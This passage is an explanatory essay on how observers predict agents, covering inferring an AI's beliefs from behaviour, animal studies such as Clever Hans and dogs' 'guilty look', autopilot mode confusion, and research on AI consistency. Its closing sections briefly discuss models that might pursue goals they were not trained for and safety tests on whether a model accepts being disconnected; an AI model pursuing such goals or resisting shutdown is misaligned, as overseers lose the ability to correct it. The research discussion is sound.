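| The same, but the AI's beliefs about the training environment may be off by up to 10 points | −55 points | −88 points |
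| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues its own idea of a cure, which includes at least 90% of real cures | −64 points | −82 points |
| The new patients are older and 90% are at level 1, for reasons the observer doesn't know | −55 points | −100 points |
| Something about blood pressure will change | −100 points | −100 points |

The observer could rule out a treatment if a number in either column were above zero, but none is. In the last row, having watched the AI doesn't help the observer predict what it will do. Bellot and colleagues proved that this is true for any data if the observer knows only which variables will change and not how. The figures for older patients are for those at level 1. They come from a cruder formula, so the AI may be more predictable than they suggest.

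Not knowing the agent's goal is just as damaging. If the observer has no idea how the AI's notion of a cure relates to the real one, both figures fall to −100. A world model can't replace the assumptions about what an agent wants that Armstrong and Mindermann found necessary.

Some of an agent's beliefs remain hidden even in the environment where the observer has watched it. Suppose a treatment cures 70 per cent of the women who receive it. A common test of fairness asks whether the same patients would have done equally well had they been men. Whatever the agent has done so far, it could believe that anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent of them would have been cured, because nobody can observe the same patient as both a woman and a man. The observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether the agent means to be fair.

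Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a degree of rationality and consistency that some systems may lack. The bounds describe what the agent believes about each treatment, so to predict its choice, the observer has to assume that it picks the treatment it believes is better.

The observer can easily allow for an agent that misses small differences between treatments. It should rule out a treatment only if the other's advantage is sure to exceed the largest difference the agent might miss. When 90 per cent of the training patients are at level 1, B's advantage is at least 35 points (90 minus 55). An agent that misses differences of up to 20 points will still choose B, but one that misses differences of up to 40 points might not.

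When an agent departs further from rationality, the observer needs to know the rule that connects the agent's beliefs to its choices. If the agent always takes the treatment it believes is worse, the same bounds apply and the observer reverses the prediction. But if the AI tries to cure patients on some days and keep them ill on others, like the chess engine with two goals, proving that it believes B is better isn't enough to predict which treatment it will choose.

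## What does predicting animals teach?

People were predicting animals' behavior long before they had machines to predict. A dog can't tell its owner what it wants or believes, so the owner has to infer this from its behavior. An owner who comes home to a dog that crouches and looks away often concludes that it has broken a rule and feels guilty. The owner can check whether the dog broke a rule, for example by seeing if a sausage is missing.

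### What the guilty look tracks

In *Disambiguating the "Guilty Look"* (2009), Horowitz filmed 14 dogs to test this idea. Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and then left the room. Either the dog ate the treat or Horowitz took it away first. She also varied what she told the owners, so some heard that their dog had eaten the treat when it hadn't. Owners scolded the dogs they believed had disobeyed and greeted the others warmly.

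Dogs showed more of the guilty look when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the forbidden treat. The look was strongest in dogs that were scolded when they hadn't eaten it. Perhaps the dogs that had eaten the treat expected a scolding, while the others were surprised by it. An owner can therefore predict that a scolded dog will look guilty, but can't infer from the look that the dog misbehaved.

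Many owners say their dog looks guilty before they have found anything wrong. Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are Owners' Reports of Their Dogs' 'Guilty Look' Influenced by the Dogs' Action*, tested this with 96 owners and their dogs. An experimenter either let the dog eat forbidden food or removed the food, and then either replaced it or left its place empty. The owner returned, watched the dog for ten seconds without speaking to or touching it, and said whether it had eaten the food.

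| | Owners who said "eaten", food back in place | Owners who said "eaten", place empty |
|---|---|---|
| Dog had eaten the food | 15 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Experimenter had removed the food | 11 of 24 | 15 of 24 |

Owners accused 26 of the 48 dogs that had eaten the food and 26 of the 48 that hadn't, so they were right exactly half the time. A study of this size can't rule out that owners have a small ability to tell the difference, since a true accuracy of up to about 60 per cent would fit the results. The experimenter's presence may also have made some dogs forget the command.

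In a 2012 study by Hecht and two colleagues, owners did better than chance at telling whether their dog had misbehaved. But as Ostojić and colleagues explain, those owners had already seen how their dog behaved in an earlier trial, and probably expected it to do the same again. When Hecht's team looked only at the owners most likely to be relying on the dog's greeting, those owners couldn't reliably tell. The dog's past behavior seems to have been more useful to owners than its greeting.

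### The horse that read his questioners

In 1904 a Berlin horse called Clever Hans answered questions about arithmetic, spelling, dates and music by tapping his foot. A panel of 13 experts found no trickery, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*. Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught the horse to reason, and anyone who shared this belief could predict Hans's answers very well.

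The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then asked Hans questions whose answers nobody present knew. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst compared the results with those from trials in which the questioner knew the answer.

| Task | Right when the questioner knew | Right when the questioner didn't know |
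|---|---|---|
| Tap the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Find a given word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans's public successes couldn't show whether he was reading the cards or the questioner, because he would usually have answered correctly either way. If he was reading the cards, he should have got only about 2 per cent wrong in the blind tests, as he did when the questioner knew the answer. He got 92 per cent wrong, so each wrong answer was roughly 40 times more likely if he was reading the questioner.

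To find out which sense Hans was using, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans gave the right answer in 89 per cent of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, and in only 2 of the 35 in which he certainly couldn't. (Horse Journals gives these percentages, 89 and 6, as the results for questioners who did and didn't know the answer.)

Pfungst eventually spotted the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Other questioners made the same movements without knowing it. In most stopwatch timings, the jerk came before the horse's reaction, although the timings were less clear for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest. More convincingly, Pfungst could make Hans give any answer by moving on purpose, and make him fail by keeping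 still.

Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions spoken only in the mind. He tested this by blocking the supposed sound waves in 20 trials, and Hans got 19 wrong. In 28 trials where he left the waves a path, Hans got every answer right. But when Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans sometimes answered correctly with the sound blocked. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. If von Osten's expectations affected how he moved, they helped produce the results he predicted.

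Hans was also an observer, who could predict when a person wanted him to stop tapping, without understanding the question or sharing the person's reasoning. But the rule he had learned from von Osten carried over only partly to strangers. About forty people got answers from him more or less readily, but at first he was reliable only with von Osten and one other regular questioner. Many of the others jerked their heads too early, too late or not at all.

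Blind tests sometimes support owners' claims about their animals. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues tested Rico, a border collie whose owners said he knew more than 200 words. He had to fetch named objects from a room where nobody was present to cue him. He chose correctly 37 times out of 40, compared with about four expected from guessing.

### Does experience help people read animals?

Amici, Waterman and colleagues (2019), in *The ability to recognize dog emotions depends on the cultural milieu*, showed 89 adults and 77 children aged five or six photographs of dogs, chimpanzees and people, and asked them which emotion each face showed. For the animals, the right answer depended on what was happening when the photograph was taken. An "angry" dog was attacking another dog or about to, so recognising anger came close to predicting an attack.

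The adults belonged to four groups: 24 European dog owners, 24 Europeans without dogs, 18 Muslims who had grown up in mainly Muslim countries but had lived in Europe for at least three years, and 23 Muslims living in Morocco. No one in the last two groups owned a dog. Amici and colleagues chose these groups because Europeans generally treat dogs as part of the family, while traditional communities in Muslim countries rarely do.

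Both European groups recognised dog emotions better than both Muslim groups (all p < 0.001). Post-hoc tests showed no difference between European dog owners and non-owners, or between Muslims in Europe and in Morocco. Where people had grown up seemed to be what mattered. Amici and colleagues give no standardised effect size, so the existence of the gap is clearer than its size.

The gap may not be specific to dogs. The European groups also did better with the human faces, probably because all the people photographed were white Westerners. Amici and colleagues point out that the groups did equally well with chimpanzees, which suggests that the Europeans weren't simply better at reading animals. But everyone did badly with chimpanzees, so a difference between the groups would have been hard to detect.

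Among the children, upbringing had no detectable effect. Even in Morocco, they recognised anger in dogs about as well as in people. Children did worse with dogs than with people for most other emotions, so the skill appears to develop later, through learning. A later study, *Matters of development and experience* (2023), found that both age and daily experience with dogs improved people's judgements, though its groups with and without that experience differed in size. It is still unclear whether living with a dog adds much to growing up around dogs.

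People aren't necessarily good at reading the emotions of animals closely related to them. *Comparing emotion inferences from dogs, panins and humans* (2022) tested how well people infer emotions from dogs and from panins (chimpanzees and bonobos). Participants read dogs better. Panins' faces are built much like ours, but they use different combinations of muscles to express similar emotions. The study attributes the difference in performance to exposure, but domestication could also explain it, since participants had probably met tame dogs and captive apes.

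Adults in Amici and colleagues' study were better at picking the situation in which the photograph was taken than at rating the emotion. They may find it easier to say what an animal is doing than what it feels. But they always did the situation task second, with the same pictures, so practice may explain the improvement.

### Minds or rules about behaviour?

Charles Darwin thought that monkeys were capable of elaborate deceit and that insects could solve problems. *On Aims and Methods of Cognitive Ethology* recounts that he relied on individual observations rather than experiments. C. Lloyd Morgan, widely regarded as the father of comparative psychology (Karin-D'Arcy, 2005, *The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology*), proposed a stricter standard. Under Morgan's canon, researchers shouldn't explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it.

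The case of the horse Clever Hans seems to support Morgan's canon, since watching for a nod is a lower faculty than arithmetic, but nobody could have used the canon alone to work out what the cue was or when Hans would fail. Pfungst's explanation was better because it predicted the horse's failures as well as his successes.

In *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology*, Dennett (1983) defended the intentional stance as a tool for studying animals. He thought researchers needed a way to describe behaviour that allowed talk of beliefs and desires without committing them too early to a particular inner mechanism. His example was the calls of vervet monkeys.

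Suppose a vervet calls when it sees a leopard, and the others run up trees. The caller may simply call whenever it is frightened. It may want the others to climb, or it may want them to believe that there is a leopard. If it is only frightened, it should call even when it is alone. If it wants the others to climb, it should stop once they are in the trees. If it wants to inform them, it shouldn't call to monkeys that are already looking at the leopard. Researchers can use the intentional stance in this way to come up with experiments without first deciding what is going on inside the monkey.

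Deception does not settle whether an animal attributes beliefs to others. Suppose a vervet that is losing a fight gives the leopard call when there is no leopard, and its rivals flee. The vervet may want them to hold a false belief. But Bennett (1988), in *Thoughts about Thoughts*, observes that in such cases the other animal's behavior is what serves the deceiver's desires. The vervet would gain just as much if it knew only that this call makes others run.

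The psychologist Daniel Povinelli turned this problem into a general argument about experiments with apes. Suppose a chimpanzee leaves a banana alone when a stronger rival is facing it. The chimpanzee may understand that the rival sees the banana, or it may have learned that rivals take food they are facing. The chimpanzee can tell what the rival sees only from outward signs, such as the direction of the rival's face, so a rule that links those signs directly to the rival's next move will make the same prediction without any idea of seeing.

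To separate the two, researchers need a situation in which the chimpanzee hasn't seen how others behave but has relevant experience of its own. They could let it try on two visors that differ outwardly only in colour, a red one it can see through and a blue one it can't. The chimpanzee then has to beg for food from one of two people, one wearing each visor. If it has never watched anyone wearing the visors, it can't choose by a rule learned from other people's behaviour. If it understands seeing, it should choose the person in the red visor.

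Even this test doesn't settle whether the chimpanzee understands what others see. It might have noticed that it couldn't find things while wearing the blue visor, and expect others wearing the visor to have the same trouble. It would then be using itself as the model, much as a person does in simulation.

An observer can sometimes predict what a chimpanzee will do without knowing whether it understands seeing or has only learned rules about faces. But as with Dennett's bar-pressing mouse, the right attribution helps when circumstances change. An observer who correctly assumes that the chimpanzee understands seeing can predict what it will do with barriers, visors and darkness without learning a separate rule for each, but the same assumption will lead to confident mistakes if the chimpanzee has only learned rules about faces.

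### What carries over to AI systems

The animal studies support the hope that an observer can learn useful rules about an AI system without sharing its reasoning. Pfungst could control Hans without reasoning as Hans did. But he found his rule by changing one condition at a time, while von Osten, who had spent far longer with Hans, still misunderstood him.

People who learn to predict animals through long contact also rely on traits they share with animals but not with AI systems. As Amici and colleagues note, humans and other mammals share the physiological basis of basic emotions. Someone who has never met a particular dog can guess that it will seek food, avoid pain and defend itself when cornered. An AI system has no body to feed or protect, so an observer can't assume it has these needs. If it writes that it is hungry or afraid, those words are weaker evidence of what it will do next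 than a dog's growl is.

People and dogs have also had at least 30,000 years to get used to each other, and people probably favoured dogs that communicated well with them. Developers train AI systems to be easy to work with too, but over a much shorter time. A system that people find easy to read may still be hard to predict, just as owners easily recognise a dog's guilty look but can't use it to tell whether the dog has stolen food.

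Animals also change slowly. A dog's habits shift with age and training, but a rule that worked last month will usually work this month, and much of what an owner learns from one dog helps with the next. A developer, however, can replace an AI model overnight without changing its name. An observer who had confirmed a rule with 90 fresh cases, as in the slot-machine example, would need to test it again on the new model.

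AI systems are at least easier to retest than animals. Pfungst had to put up a tent in von Osten's courtyard, befriend the horse and persuade von Osten to accept proper blinders. An observer who suspects that an AI system is relying on a hint in the question can often delete the hint, restart the system and ask again.

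## How well do people predict machines, from autopilots to language models?

When the researcher Earl Wiener studied pilots of the new computerised airliners in the 1980s, he found that they kept asking what the automation was doing, why it had done that and what it would do next. They asked these questions even though engineers wrote the autopilot's rules, it follows them the same way every time, and airlines train pilots to use it.

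### Pilots and their autopilots

The flight management system is a computer that can fly an aircraft along a route the pilots have typed in. Its behaviour depends on its mode, the setting that determines which target it pursues and how. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes Boeing researchers who say a typical airliner has about 25 modes. Pilots select many of these modes, but the system also changes mode on its own, for example when the aircraft reaches a set height or climbs too steeply to keep its speed.

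For *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. The 135 who replied had flown this type of aircraft for 944 hours on average. About two thirds of them agreed that the automation still surprised them at times, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes or features they didn't understand. Pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply, so the shares among all the pilots surveyed could be lower.

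Sarter and Woods then gave 20 pilots an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fewer than six had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but most of the 20 struggled with unusual ones. Just before take-off, each pilot had to say how he would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen said they would pull back the throttles, reverse the engines and brake. But below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Only four pilots said at once that they would disconnect it, and one of those four thought this was just standard procedure. Some of the others argued later that they could have held the levers back by hand. Their spoken answers also can't show what they would have done on a runway.

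Six of the 20 pilots were still finishing their training on the aircraft. Five of these six forgot at least once to switch on a mode for reaching a new target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But experience made a major difference in only three of the tasks. Pilots rarely have to abandon a take-off, so ordinary flying gives them little chance to discover what the throttle does below 64 knots. Similarly, an observer who watches the slot-machine program only at machines that nearly always pay out has little chance to discover how it behaves at other machines.

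Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, use the term "automation surprises", from earlier work with Billings, for cases where the automation does something the crew didn't expect or fails to do something they expected. They found that surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction while the pilots have gaps in their understanding of how it works and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing. Crews usually notice the problem from the aircraft's movement rather than from the displays, which may leave them little time to correct it.

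### How a hidden mode makes a machine look inconsistent

On early versions of the Airbus A320, pilots set the descent with a knob and read the setting in a small window. A button switched between two modes. In one mode the number was an angle, so "-3.3" meant a descent of 3.3 degrees. In the other it was a speed in hundreds of feet per minute, so "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute.

Suppose a pilot always selects these two digits and never checks the mode, which is the angle mode on nine approaches out of ten. He will see the same setting produce a gentle descent nine times and a very steep one the tenth time, and may conclude that the machine has an occasional random fault. If he takes the mode into account, he can write the machine's policy in two lines and always predict it correctly. The calendar traveller likewise looked random to an observer who ignored the date. The pilot's problem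 is much easier, because the missing variable has only two values and he can read it off the panel.

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was approaching Strasbourg. The captain had briefed a descent of 3.3 degrees, which Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* equates to about 800 feet a minute. Instead, the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute and hit a mountain about 45 seconds later. Eighty-seven of the 96 people on board died.

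According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Airbus A320-111*, investigators thought it highly probable that the crew had set the right digits in the wrong mode, but they couldn't prove it. The panel showed the active mode beside the number, so the crew could have seen the mistake. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) records that the captain had 8,806 flying hours, but only 162 on the A320.

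The hidden mode was one of several problems. The two pilots had never flown together and communicated badly, neither monitored the descent properly, and the aircraft had no system to warn them that they were close to the ground. After the accident, a new version of the display showed the faster descent as "-3300". This made the two modes much harder to confuse without changing how the autopilot worked.

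A mode can also change as a side effect of another action. Sarter and Woods describe a crash at Bangalore in which the pilot selected a lower height while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Within that range, selecting a lower height also switched the system to a mode that idles the engines and ignores any height limits the pilots have programmed. The crew didn't realise what had happened until ten seconds before impact. To predict the change, the pilot would have had to know the rule and notice that the aircraft was close enough to its target for the rule to apply.

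### Learning when a machine will be wrong

Sometimes a user only needs to predict whether a machine's answer will be right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how well people learn to do this. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to play a game in which they judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. A program named Marvin recommended an answer. The worker could accept it or press a "compute" button to get the right answer.

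Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Pressing "compute" earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. Bansal and colleagues decided at random which kinds of object were defective, so workers couldn't use their own knowledge to judge them. To earn money, they had to learn when Marvin made mistakes.

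In the simplest version, Marvin was wrong about every object that fitted a rule such as "small and circle" and right about everything else. One worker learned this rule by making mistakes. She first stopped trusting Marvin on small red circles. Marvin's mistakes on small blue circles then surprised her, and after a few more losses she worked out that colour didn't matter. She made most of her wrong choices before about round 45 and eventually made the best choice every time.

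The worker could in principle have learned the rule much sooner. If objects differ in size, colour and shape, with two possibilities for each, there are 12 rules that combine two features. A mistake on a small red circle leaves only three: "small and red", "red and circle" and "small and circle". A mistake on a small blue circle then leaves only "small and circle". But she didn't know that the rule combined exactly two features, and she had to remember what she had seen.

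Workers earned less when Marvin's mistakes followed a more complex rule that joined two simple ones, such as "red and square, or small and circle". With three visible features, there are 12 simple rules and up to 66 joined ones. Earnings also generally fell as the number of visible features rose. With five features, there are 40 simple rules and up to 780 joined ones.

Bansal and colleagues also varied how reliably the rule separated Marvin's mistakes from its correct answers.

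| Chance of a mistake outside the rule | Chance of a mistake inside the rule | Average gain from accepting outside the rule | Share of workers making the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 0 | 0.85 | 4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 1 cent | Stayed close to 50% |

In all four conditions, the best policy is to press "compute" if the object fits the rule and accept otherwise. Workers gradually learned this when Marvin made mistakes only on objects that fit the rule, although more randomness made it harder. When Marvin had a 0.7 chance of a mistake on those objects, there were more rounds in which it was right but fewer than half of the workers trusted it. Workers hardly improved when Marvin could also make mistakes on objects that didn't fit the rule.

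This makes sense given how much one mistake reveals. If Marvin is never wrong outside the rule, a mistake on a small red circle eliminates nine of the 12 simple rules, even if Marvin is sometimes right inside the rule. In the last condition, the same mistake eliminates none. An observer who knows the error probabilities and starts with all 12 rules equally likely can conclude only that the rule has a 65 per cent chance of being one of the three that cover the object.

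The payoffs may also have contributed to the poor result in the last condition. Accepting outside the rule earned only a quarter as much on average as in the other conditions, so workers had less reason to keep looking for a pattern and would have lost little by giving up and always pressing "compute".

Each condition had only 25 workers, and Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying, which left about 19. This probably also removed some who tried and failed to learn the rule, so the results may overstate how well people learn. It also makes the failure in the last condition more convincing, because even the better workers did badly. But the task was artificial. A doctor who uses a diagnostic program can often judge the patient herself, and may have some idea of which cases are difficult. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research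 has compared different patterns of AI errors, so it isn't clear how well these results apply to other tasks.

### What people expect of a language model

Unlike the workers with Marvin, people usually come to a language model with expectations. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans’ Mental Models of AI*, measured some of these expectations with trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. Their 203 participants each answered 16 sets of 12 questions. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system.

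A third of the participants never learned how they or the other player had done. On average, they expected another person to score 0.8 points more than themselves, and an AI to score 3 points more. Participants also expected an AI's scores to vary less from topic to topic than a person's. The researchers ran the experiment in January 2023, and language models have since become much better at trivia, so it may now be reasonable to expect an AI to win easily.

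The other participants saw the real scores after each set. Kelly and colleagues had chosen AI systems that scored about as well as the human players on each topic. Participants adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. So people can learn roughly how many questions a system will get right fairly quickly, but this is easier than predicting which questions it will get wrong.

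To predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly, people have to generalise from answers they have seen to questions they haven't tried. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

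For most pairs of questions picked at random, participants didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds. On new pairs, BERT distinguished a pair that had changed most people's minds from one that hadn't 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT also predicted that people would change their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent). These results suggest that people generalise about language models in a fairly regular way.

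But a language model may not make mistakes where people expect them. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, solved a problem about income and saving but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It correctly answered a question about players swapping positions in a football match, then got an almost identical one wrong. It also answered a question about Hume's theory of morality correctly but failed to identify which of two actions was clearly wrong. In each case, people who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right. That would often be a sensible inference about a person, because people who can solve economics problems can usually do arithmetic.

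Because of such inferences, a more capable model can be less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who works out what the first model can do, and uses it only for arithmetic, will get only right answers. If she assumes the second model can do all three and uses it equally for each, a third of its answers will be wrong.

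Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models, using BERT to estimate what people would expect of each. When right and wrong answers counted equally, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. The researchers then weighted the score for cautious users, who would rely on a model only if at least 99 per cent sure of its answer. GPT-4 now came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392.

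This reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. With the second weighting, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong. The figures imply that people would have given both models a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right on those questions, differing by perhaps one or two percentage points. Vafa and colleagues estimated the scores from 500 random pairs of questions, so a difference this small could be due to chance. The two questions in most random pairs also have little to do with each other, so the scores largely reflect what people expected before seeing any answer. All eight models are now old, and users normally see many answers before deciding what to rely on a model for.

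### Do explanations help?

An explanation could help a user predict a machine if it shows what the machine will do in other cases. Bansal and colleagues point out that some explanations may describe how a system works without making clear when it will fail. Checking an explanation can also take a user as long as doing the task without the machine.

Kelly and colleagues cite research in which counterfactual examples improved people's predictions of an AI system. A counterfactual example shows how the system's answer would change if the case were slightly different. For instance, a bank customer might learn that a program would have approved her loan if she had earned 2,000 more a year. From this she learns something about how the program would treat other applicants. The example works much like a membership query in L*, except that someone else has chosen the query. But an explanation can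 also change people's view of how intelligent a system is, which may make them more confident without making their predictions more accurate.

### What makes a machine learnable, and what an update undoes

People learn to predict a machine more easily if they can see the setting that its behaviour depends on, as the A320's new display helped pilots to do. It also helps if the machine's mistakes follow a short rule, as the theory of learnability would suggest, and if it is reliable everywhere else. A language model's mistakes may depend on details of a question that a user wouldn't think to check, so they will look random to her.

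Bansal and colleagues recommend considering this when choosing between two systems, because the more accurate one isn't always more useful. Suppose Marvin checks 100 objects, including 20 small circles and 10 large squares, with the same payoffs as before.

| Marvin's mistakes | Accuracy | What the worker does | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 small circles | 80% | Computes small circles and accepts the rest | $3.20 |
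| 10 objects with no pattern | 90% | Accepts everything | $2.00 |
| All 10 large squares, after an update | 90% | Still computes small circles and accepts the rest | $1.20 |
| 10 of the small circles, after an update | 90% | Still computes small circles and accepts the rest | $3.20 |

Although the version in the first row is less accurate than the one with patternless mistakes, the worker earns more with it because she knows when to ignore it. If an update moves the mistakes from small circles to large squares, Marvin becomes more accurate but her earnings fall by almost two thirds. She could earn $3.60 by learning the new rule, but first she has to notice that the old one no longer works. In earlier work, Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate update can make people and an AI system perform worse together if it makes new mistakes where people have learned to trust it.

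Even small differences between software versions can cause trouble. During Sarter and Woods's survey, the airline's aircraft were using three slightly different versions of the flight software. Pilots reported 54 problems with entering data, mostly because a format that one version accepted didn't work in another. These problems often arose under time pressure, and some contributed to aircraft flying at the wrong altitude.

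Pilots often cope with complicated automation by using only the few modes they know well. Similarly, a language model user can rely on the model only for tasks where she has already checked its answers. But a pilot can see which mode is active, while the user may not know when the provider has replaced the model.

Bansal and colleagues recommend training new versions to avoid mistakes in cases the old version got right, as in the last row of the table. The worker can then keep her habits without losing money. But she will still compute every small circle, including the ten that Marvin now gets right, so she won't benefit from the improvement until she tests Marvin again.

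## How consistent are current AI systems, and what helps to predict them?

Some of a language model's mistakes are random, because the model may answer the same question differently the next time. Researchers who try to measure this use "consistency" to mean at least three different things.

A model is consistent across runs if it gives the same answer every time it is asked exactly the same question. It is consistent under rewording if its answer stays the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. It is consistent in the sense used for the hotels if its choices fit one ranking. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. The cycler makes the same choice from a menu every time, but no ranking fits its choices. A program that recommends hotel A if the request contains the word "hotel", and hotel B otherwise, passes the first test and fails the second.

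*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated runs and rewording separately. The 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, worked as agents that could take actions such as browsing the web or changing a booking. Each model tried each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, and 0.36 if it succeeds on four runs out of five.

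All the models scored fairly low on consistency, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Results varied even though the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Tiny differences in how servers do the arithmetic when they are busy can change an answer.

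To test the effect of rewording, the researchers compared each model's success rate on the original instructions with its rate on paraphrases. Some models did much worse on the paraphrases, though the newest showed modest improvements. Because this comparison uses only total success rates, it shows whether rewording makes a model less successful but can miss changes in the model's answers. For example, a model that solved half the tasks in the original wording and only the other half after rewording would get a perfect score.

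### How much of the error varies from run to run?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models make the same mistakes each time or different ones. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. "Error incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model repeats every mistake exactly, and 1 if the average answer is right and all of the error is scatter.

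This example uses the Brier score, one of three measures of error that Hägele and colleagues used. Three systems answer ten multiple-choice questions many times each. The stubborn system always gets the same six right and gives the same wrong answers to the other four. The wavering system gives the right answer to every question 60 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer the rest of the time. The careful system also alternates between the right answer and one particular wrong answer on each question, but it is right 95 per cent of the time.

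A wrong answer has a Brier score of 2, so the wavering system's average error is 0.4 × 2, or 0.8. Its average answer puts 0.6 on the right option and 0.4 on the wrong one, so bias² is 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32. The remaining 0.48 is variance, so error incoherence is 0.48/0.8, or 60 per cent.

| System | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence | Answers that an observer with a long record can predict |
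|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Wavering | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% | 60% |
| Careful | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 95% | 95% |

The stubborn and wavering systems are equally accurate, and error incoherence separates them well. But the careful system has the highest error incoherence of the three, even though it is much easier to predict than the wavering one. Error incoherence leaves out how often a system is wrong, so an observer can't use it alone to judge how predictable the system is.

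### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt from run to run, so the variance in those answers comes partly from the prompt.

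In every setting, error incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers split the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer runs had clearly higher error incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

This controls for how hard each question is, but another explanation remains. A short argument may be able to support only one answer to a question when long arguments can support several. Long runs would then end in more varied answers whichever model produced them. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also slightly reduced error incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4, which is evidence against length as the cause. An observer can still use the correlation to predict that a model is less likely to repeat its answer if it reasoned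 for much longer than it usually does on that question.

The results on model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their error incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of their remaining error.

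Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. If the observer averages four answers from the wavering system, variance falls from 0.48 to 0.12 and error incoherence from 60 to 27 per cent. This works for exam questions, but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as deleting a file.

### Is "incoherence" the right word?

The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that readers will take "incoherent" to mean lacking a stable goal, when the measure is only a ratio. A model with a tiny variance counts as almost perfectly incoherent if its bias is even tinier. The measure also rates a broken model as perfectly coherent if it gives the same answer to everything. The post also argues that the results on model size mostly point to the opposite trend. In Gemma 3, another family of models, error incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of general-knowledge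 questions and rose slightly only on the hardest group. The post adds that the small networks in the artificial task had a large bias because they lacked ability, which is little evidence of whether a capable model would pursue the wrong goal.

One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that the term "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Hägele and colleagues then revised their online summary, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent.

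Another co-author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, defended the measure. He argued that AI companies work hard to reduce their models' total error but don't try to change how it divides into bias and variance, so it is worth finding out what the remaining errors look like. If they are mostly variance, he wrote, a model that pursues a goal it wasn't trained for is unlikely to pursue the same one next time. He accepted that the measure's relationship with model size is complex but called its relationship with task length extremely robust.

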